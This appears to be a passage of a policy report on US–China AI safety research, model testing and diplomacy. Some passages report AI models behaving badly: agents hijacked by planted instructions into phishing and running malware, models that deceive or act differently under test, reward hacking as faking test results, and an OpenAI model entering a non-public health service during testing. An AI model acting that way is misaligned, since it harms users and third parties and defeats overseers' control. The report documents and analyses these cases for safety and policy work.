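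The effect of random rewards is also puzzling, since right and wrong answers earn them equally often. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues traced it to GRPO's limit on how far an update can shift a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and a token's probability starts at 0.9, so its floor is 0.72 and its ceiling is 1.08. If the probability falls below the floor, it can't be pushed down further but can still be pushed up. The ceiling would block upward pushes in the same way, but this token can't reach it because no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards therefore raise the token's probability on average, and the model does more of what it already tended to do.

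Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues' own results also support the suspicion. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, the false and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which reproduced the original result, adds that the test setup probably made Qwen's starting score too low, in which case some of the gain came from the model getting used to the test format.

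A rival explanation is that strong models benefit from random rewards, regardless of which developer made the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested two saved versions of one Olmo model, one trained on 3,896 billion tokens and the other on just 5 billion more. Both received the same answers and the same random rewards, yet the results differed, so a short stretch of training can evidently change how a model responds. Researchers could run this comparison because the Allen Institute publishes intermediate versions of its models. *Checking the Checkers* regards the question as open.

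The same mistake could easily happen in safety research. A training method that seems to make Qwen more honest might only bring out a behavior that Qwen already had and Llama lacks. Shao and colleagues recommend testing methods on several model families. Researchers have found emergent misalignment in both American and Chinese models, so it has passed this check. If separation left each side with only its own models, the check would be much harder, and researchers on one side could believe a false result for years.

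### American and British tests of Chinese models

Government testers also use published weights. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It included jailbreak attacks, in which a user words a request so that the model does something it would normally refuse, and agent hijacking attacks, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email.

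CAISI found that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

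Later tests gave more mixed results. In July 2026, CAISI reported that publicly known attacks never hijacked Z.ai's GLM-5.2. An automated system that searched for new attacks needed more attempts against it than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against American closed ones. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The same month, UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards of Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. They published this finding four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

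There are good reasons to be wary of tests run by a rival government. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and described reliance on foreign AI as "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's official tasks include looking for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. Its political test covered only Chinese party narratives, so it could not have detected a bias towards official American positions.

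CAISI also tested the two sides' safeguards differently. It downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, but it tested the American models as customers get them, including any separate filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own service might have given different results. The approach is still reasonable for a model that anyone can download, and it may even overstate how safe the model is, because people who run the weights themselves can remove its refusals.

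This stems from a disagreement about what makes a model safe. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the American podcaster Nathan Labenz's account of a two-week trip in July 2026, explains that Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers, while American debate focuses on the worst use anyone could make of the weights. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in its *Nature* paper on R1. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and said that adding the company's risk-control system raised the level of safety considerably. Chinese officials can make cloud companies inside China stop hosting a dangerous model, but Labenz sees a blind spot in this approach because no other government could recall the same weights.

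Independent testers broadly support CAISI's ranking. Concordia AI runs a public monitor that initially covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. By July 2026 it covered 47 models. Labenz reports that Concordia and FAR.AI, an American research group, both find that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resist misuse best, followed by Google's and xAI's, and then Chinese models. Concordia is based in Beijing and has no obvious reason to favour American companies. Labenz argues that most of the gap between American and Chinese models would disappear if OpenAI and Anthropic were excluded. Anthropic sponsored his podcast, although he also praises several Chinese policies.

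### Chinese tests and unequal access

Testing foreign models is harder for Chinese institutes than for CAISI. CAISI can download DeepSeek's or Z.ai's weights without asking, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not accept customers in China. American companies also give CAISI versions of their models without the outer filters, so it can measure their full abilities. A Chinese institute that managed to get an ordinary account could test only the filtered model and might underestimate its abilities.

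The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, tests Chinese models. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that CAICT found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *ChinAI #351*, from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, covers CAICT's 2025 assessments, most of which do not name the models. Foreign researchers can learn from such results that a problem exists, but not which model has it.

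### Safety research in China

The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 a month in the six months to spring 2024. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a 2026 Concordia report that found monthly output rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. The Cognitive Revolution puts the figure at 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Together, these figures would imply about 31 to 38 a month in June 2025. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month, so China could be level with them or several times behind.

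Much of this work closely follows Western research. Chinese groups, like Western ones, have written about models that deceive users, copy themselves or behave differently when they detect a test. In July 2026, Labenz attended the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University's College of AI. Speakers credited Apollo Research, METR, Palisade Research, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute in their slides, and the organisers said they had modelled the centre on research centres in Berkeley and London. They plan to send students abroad and host foreign researchers, so travel restrictions on either side could damage the centre more than a ban on joint papers would.

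Chinese and Western researchers also develop similar ideas separately. At an event in Shanghai, Labenz saw a Chinese proposal to confine dangerous knowledge to certain experts in a mixture-of-experts model, so that a developer could switch those experts off. The American company AE Studio had just published closely related work with Anthropic. The Chinese group has apparently not published its version, so the two teams cannot yet compare results.

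AI safety research in the United States and China differs more in its institutions than in its topics. In the United States, privately funded non-profits started much of the field. China has few such groups, and most of its safety researchers work at universities. A state-affiliated Chinese think tank ranks loss of control over advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near future. However, Wagner and Lindblad report in *AI Safety in China* that the country's AI regulator drew attention to the same risk in September 2026.

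China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and other institutions launched the China AI Development and Safety Research Network in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the network presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. But it is a loose coalition, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay that draws on Carnegie's research. The members include CAICT and another institute with government ties. According to the essay, their government ties give them influence in Beijing but make foreign partners wonder whether a Chinese co-author is free to disagree with the state.

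The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most systematic public testing. It wrote a framework with Concordia that sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger precautions. The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. Concordia ran the biological and chemical tests. The report cites Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which CAISI has used to test Chinese models.

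In November 2026, Tse and colleagues adapted the framework to open-weight models. Many of the original precautions depend on the developer still controlling the model after release, so Tse and colleagues recommend triggering pre-release warnings at lower levels of ability than for a closed model. They leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai and on comments from Stephen Casper, an American researcher.

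Casper was also a lead writer of the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a meeting of researchers in Singapore in May. Five of its 14 steering-committee members work at Chinese institutions, and others include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Such meetings help researchers agree on which problems matter, but they rarely involve joint experiments on each other's unreleased models.

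### What laboratories test and disclose

Chinese laboratories publish detailed technical reports, but these often contain little about safety. Thorbecke reports that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety results with any release in the year Concordia studied. Z.ai published no results for safeguards or agent security with GLM-5.2, according to CAISI.

American companies also have gaps in their safety work. AI News reports that most developers of frontier models gave no results for the tests of fairness, security and human control in Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the responsible-AI tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind highest for their safety practices, but the institute says in a summary that even the leading companies are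 retreating from earlier commitments.

| Measure | Chinese laboratories and researchers | American laboratories and researchers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-safety papers a month, mid-2026 | 50–60 | 50 to a few hundred, including other English-speaking countries | A count of both with the same rules |
| Safety results published with models | 5 of 10 leading developers | Patchy; most give no results on the AI Index's tests | The same count for American companies |
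| Company safety frameworks, end of 2025 | None among the 12 published worldwide | Most of the 12 | Evidence that companies follow them |
| Resistance to misuse | Weaker | Strongest at OpenAI and Anthropic | Tests of Chinese companies' complete services |
| Safety staff and spending | Few figures | Few figures | Common definitions |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts 12 frameworks, including those of Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies that promised frameworks at the Seoul summit in 2024 had not published them when Labenz visited. He thinks Chinese companies may see setting standards as the government's job. The framework that Z.ai and Concordia published in November partly fills the gap, but it offers guidance to developers in general.

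Chinese safety practice is changing quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking tests and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. CAISI had used one of the tests, ExploitBench, on GLM-5.2 a month earlier, when Z.ai had reported no hacking results. CAISI's report may have influenced Z.ai, though the public debate about open weights and hacking could also explain the change. By October, Wagner and Lindblad had reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks.

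Contact with foreign scientists has sometimes led directly to disclosure. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek added information about the model's safety in response to the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek would not have faced those questions if it had published the paper only on its own website.

### What separation would change

Testers in the two countries already repeat each other's work, and separation would increase the duplication. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chair of a new Chinese standards group on AI safety, has called for countries to explore recognising each other's test results. Mutual recognition would save effort, but each side would have to trust the other's methods. Some duplication is useful, because CAISI's findings are more believable when a Beijing organisation ranks the models in much the same way.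 Shared software such as Inspect makes the results easier to compare, and because it is free to download, it would probably remain available after a political break.

Safeguards would spread more slowly without contact across borders. In 2025 CAISI told OpenAI about flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI has announced no arrangement for reporting flaws to a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai can read that new attacks eventually hijacked GLM-5.2, but CAISI keeps the test private, so Z.ai's engineers cannot see which attacks worked.

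This also puts American users at risk. A company that builds on Kimi or Qwen inherits the model's weaknesses, and Tse and colleagues warn that one flaw in a popular base model can affect many products. American companies therefore benefit when Chinese laboratories learn to make their models harder to hijack.

Each side would also know less about the other's failures, and the West would probably lose more. Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology company that uses an AI agent to report daily on American safety debates, but he found no English-language coverage of the Tsinghua centre's launch. Chinese researchers can follow Western work from a distance because so much of it is public and in English, while Western researchers depend more on personal contacts and a few translators such as Concordia. Thorbecke quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects each government to assume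 that the other is doing nothing about safety unless they can see more of each other's work.

Published research limits these losses. Researchers in Shanghai, for example, learned of Betley's experiment from a paper. Many safety experiments use models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and at that size Llama, Olmo and OpenAI's open-weight models are adequate substitutes for Chinese ones. Losing future Chinese releases would matter more to researchers who need to study the internals of very large models, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and results from small models may not apply to large ones.

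Supporters of restrictions can also point out that some safety methods make models more capable. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and it later made ChatGPT useful enough to sell. Work on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, has a similar effect, since an agent that stops faking test results is both safer and better at programming. Sharing such a method helps a rival compete, but withholding it leaves the rival's customers, including American ones, with less reliable agents. Publishing specific attacks or ways to remove safeguards carries a different risk because it also helps attackers.

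## Sharing safety knowledge between rival governments

Rival governments can share some safety knowledge without making each other's weapons or models more capable. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not said publicly which incidents count as serious.

### Four risks and four areas

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety is harder to separate from capability, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.

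*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, proposes judging joint work by four risks. The work could make the most advanced models more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, or reveal other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. It could also give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

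They apply these criteria to four areas: verification (checking claims about a model or a data centre), protocols (agreed procedures and definitions), infrastructure (including shared computers and research software), and evaluations (tests of what models can do).

| Area | More capable models everywhere | Help to the rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
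| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are better suited to cooperation between rivals than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't rule out any of the four areas. Their risk ratings are their own judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation. Protocols get the lowest risk ratings because they mostly consist of what everyone already knows, which also limits how much anyone can learn from them.

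### Counting calculations and testing for hacking

Suppose the two governments agreed to tell each other about any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. An inspector could check a run against that limit without seeing the model. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. An H800 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second, so the run cannot have exceeded

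9.6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations.

That is less than a fifth of the limit. The inspector would need to know the type and number of chips and how long they ran, but nothing about DeepSeek's data or methods.

The check fails if the developer has chips the inspector does not know about. A visit to a data centre could also reveal its security systems, and a government that helped design the checking equipment could build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

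A joint hacking test would be riskier. If CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a test of whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks, the tasks could show which flaws each government knows about. A good test would also give developers a score to aim for. The most sensitive part would be the techniques testers use to get a model's best performance, because a rival could use them to improve its own models. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some reasoning models.

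Some evaluations are less sensitive. The same two institutes could compare how often models make false statements, or study how to detect whether a model saw the test questions during training. The specific subject can therefore matter more than the area it falls under.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in California. Officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk specifically about AI. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

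In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues describe this as also including a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but the White House's account mentioned only the decision to use the weapons. The agreement required little change from either side, since neither had said it wanted to let AI launch nuclear weapons, and it included no way to verify compliance.

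Talks resumed under President Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI, according to *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in New York that September, during a round of trade talks (央视新闻). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

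The two governments use different names for these talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports its statement that both leaders preferred "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The difference may only be one of style, but any agreement will have to define which systems it covers.

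*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. China's public summary did not list those subjects. Testing methods also fall within one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider riskier, while an incident channel mostly involves protocol.

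Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

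Only the American side has described this agreement. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's account, reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Bessent's wording is also loose. He referred first to "any" military decisions and then to "major" military actions, and an officer who approves a hundred computer-selected targets in a minute could still count as involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

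It is unclear whether officials held the separate November round. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for it, and neither AsiaOne nor Xiong mentions such a session. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel needs

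EconoTimes notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel, what each side should report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

In June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of OpenAI's models entered parts of an Australian health-statistics service that were not open to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its security staff would have seen an intrusion by an American company's software. A quick warning from the US government could have calmed the situation, but only if OpenAI had noticed the problem and promptly told the government, and the government had considered it serious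 enough to report to China.

An agreement would therefore need rules for companies as well as governments. The warning could be limited to which systems the model had reached, when, and whether the developer had stopped it. It would not have to include how the model was trained, so it would pass all four tests that Bucknall and colleagues propose.

Both sides also have to use the channel. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Companies and governments may also prefer to hide an embarrassing accident. The channel will probably work best for incidents the other side would discover anyway, because hiding them would look worse than giving a warning.

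### Unofficial dialogues and the testing network

Scientists and former officials can discuss subjects their governments are not ready to negotiate. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior researchers including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin.

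At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, these researchers proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval. That September, in Venice, they called for research on verification. Two of the co-authors who judged verification relatively safe to share, including Siddiqui, work at the Safe AI Forum, which organises these dialogues. They therefore have an interest in finding topics that rivals can discuss. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and China's travel rules may now keep some of its best-informed company researchers at home.

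Governments that test AI models have their own network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In 2025 the members tested models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, in which Chinese testers would have had obvious expertise.

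Full membership of the network for China would raise the same problems as the joint hacking test, because members compare ways of measuring dangerous abilities. It is also unclear which Chinese institute would take the seat. China could more easily join exercises on language or on the reliability of tests. Singapore, which is a member and has hosted meetings with Chinese scientists, would be a natural organiser.

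### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States and China should pursue what he calls "AI safety in parallel" rather than wait for a binding treaty. He expects each country to take precautions mainly because its own security requires them, whatever the other does. Talks can still help each side take better precautions and see how seriously the other treats a danger.

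If American officials ask detailed questions over several meetings, they can usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought about a particular risk. The proposal therefore does not require them to trust a Chinese colleague who says that China tests for it. Sheehan thinks the United States could share approaches to testing for dangerous abilities and could learn from China's experience of registering and regulating models.

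He suggests deciding what to share by comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capability. If a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either gain well enough to apply it mechanically. When a direct technical exchange seems too risky, he would keep the discussion to general approaches.

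Sheehan concedes that parallel efforts may not be enough. They also work only if both governments want precautions at home, but Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation to "control and suppress" the technology.

### The Chinese case for cooperation

Chinese advocates of cooperation start from the fact that a model could harm China wherever it was built, if it escaped its developer's control or helped someone make a biological weapon. Several leading Chinese scientists signed the 2024 Beijing dialogue's statement, which compared the situation to the Cold War, when scientists and governments on both sides worked together to avoid nuclear catastrophe.

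At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who teaches at Tsinghua, expressed regret that relations between the two countries were worsening just as the science was advancing.

Many Chinese scholars also see a contradiction in American policy. Washington asks Beijing to be open about its models while restricting chips, visas and joint research, and a country that expects more restrictions has little reason to reveal its weaknesses. Their objection is reasonable, but Chinese laboratories would benefit from safer models even if American policy stayed the same.

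### Leaks, empty promises and chips

Sceptics fear that the United States would give away more than it received. Because China has less access to American models than CAISI has to Chinese ones, Beijing would learn more than Washington from an equal exchange of test results. But American officials know little about unreleased Chinese models or how Chinese companies decide a model is ready, and talks could help with both.

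Governments may also break their promises. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The promise on military AI would be even harder to check, because software on a drone can switch from advising an operator to acting alone without any visible change.

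China might also offer safety measures in return for chips. Sheehan himself says the United States should walk away if chips are all Chinese officials want, because a government that takes precautions only as a concession will carry them out badly. Such bargaining is easier because He and Bessent lead both the AI talks and the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) says follow-up will continue within the trade mechanism.

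There is no public sign of such a deal yet. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, but China still went ahead with the meeting. After the summit, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, its "second tier" AI chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence.

### Spending a lead on safety

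Others would rather secure a large American lead first. The best-known is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that withholding chips from China would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. A company with a rival close behind may feel it has to release a model before it has finished testing. With a large enough lead, it could pause to fix problems and still be ahead.

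Suppose the follower needs L months to reach the leader's present level, and the leader wants to stay at least M months ahead. The leader can then afford to hold back for

L − M months.

If Chinese developers needed eight months to catch up and the United States wanted to keep a three-month lead, it could halt development for five months. The relevant lead is the time Chinese developers would need to catch up from now, which may be longer than the six to ten months by which their models trailed on private tests in early 2026. If someone stole the leading developer's model weights, the lead would suddenly shrink to almost nothing.

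Amodei tried a small version of this in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continues.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its American competitors can also keep training, so the delay threatens Anthropic's position much more than the American lead over China.

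A delay of this kind therefore requires a national lead of only a few days, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by only about that long. Each day of postponement takes two to three weeks of delayed training, so at the same rate a month would take 14 to 21 months. That projection is crude, since smaller experiments would probably become less useful without a new large model, but it suggests that postponing single training runs is a weak way to gain time. The six-week delay may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix known problems.

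The leading American companies could gain months for safety work only if they all agreed to limit their research together, as well as their largest training runs. Each month gained would shorten their lead by about a month. With a lead of six to ten months, they could gain three to seven and still keep three in reserve. Nobody knows whether that would be long enough to solve the main safety problems, and the companies could use the same lead only once.

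The US government has not promised to slow down AI development once it is safely ahead of China. Bessent describes the US lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a reason to keep it. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that Washington would slow down, and might respond to tighter chip controls by refusing to talk.

A lead and a dialogue can support each other. The leader needs a reserve partly because it does not know how close its rival is or how recklessly that rival would use a powerful model. If talks and verification reduced that uncertainty, the reserve, M, could be smaller, and the United States could delay longer with the same lead.
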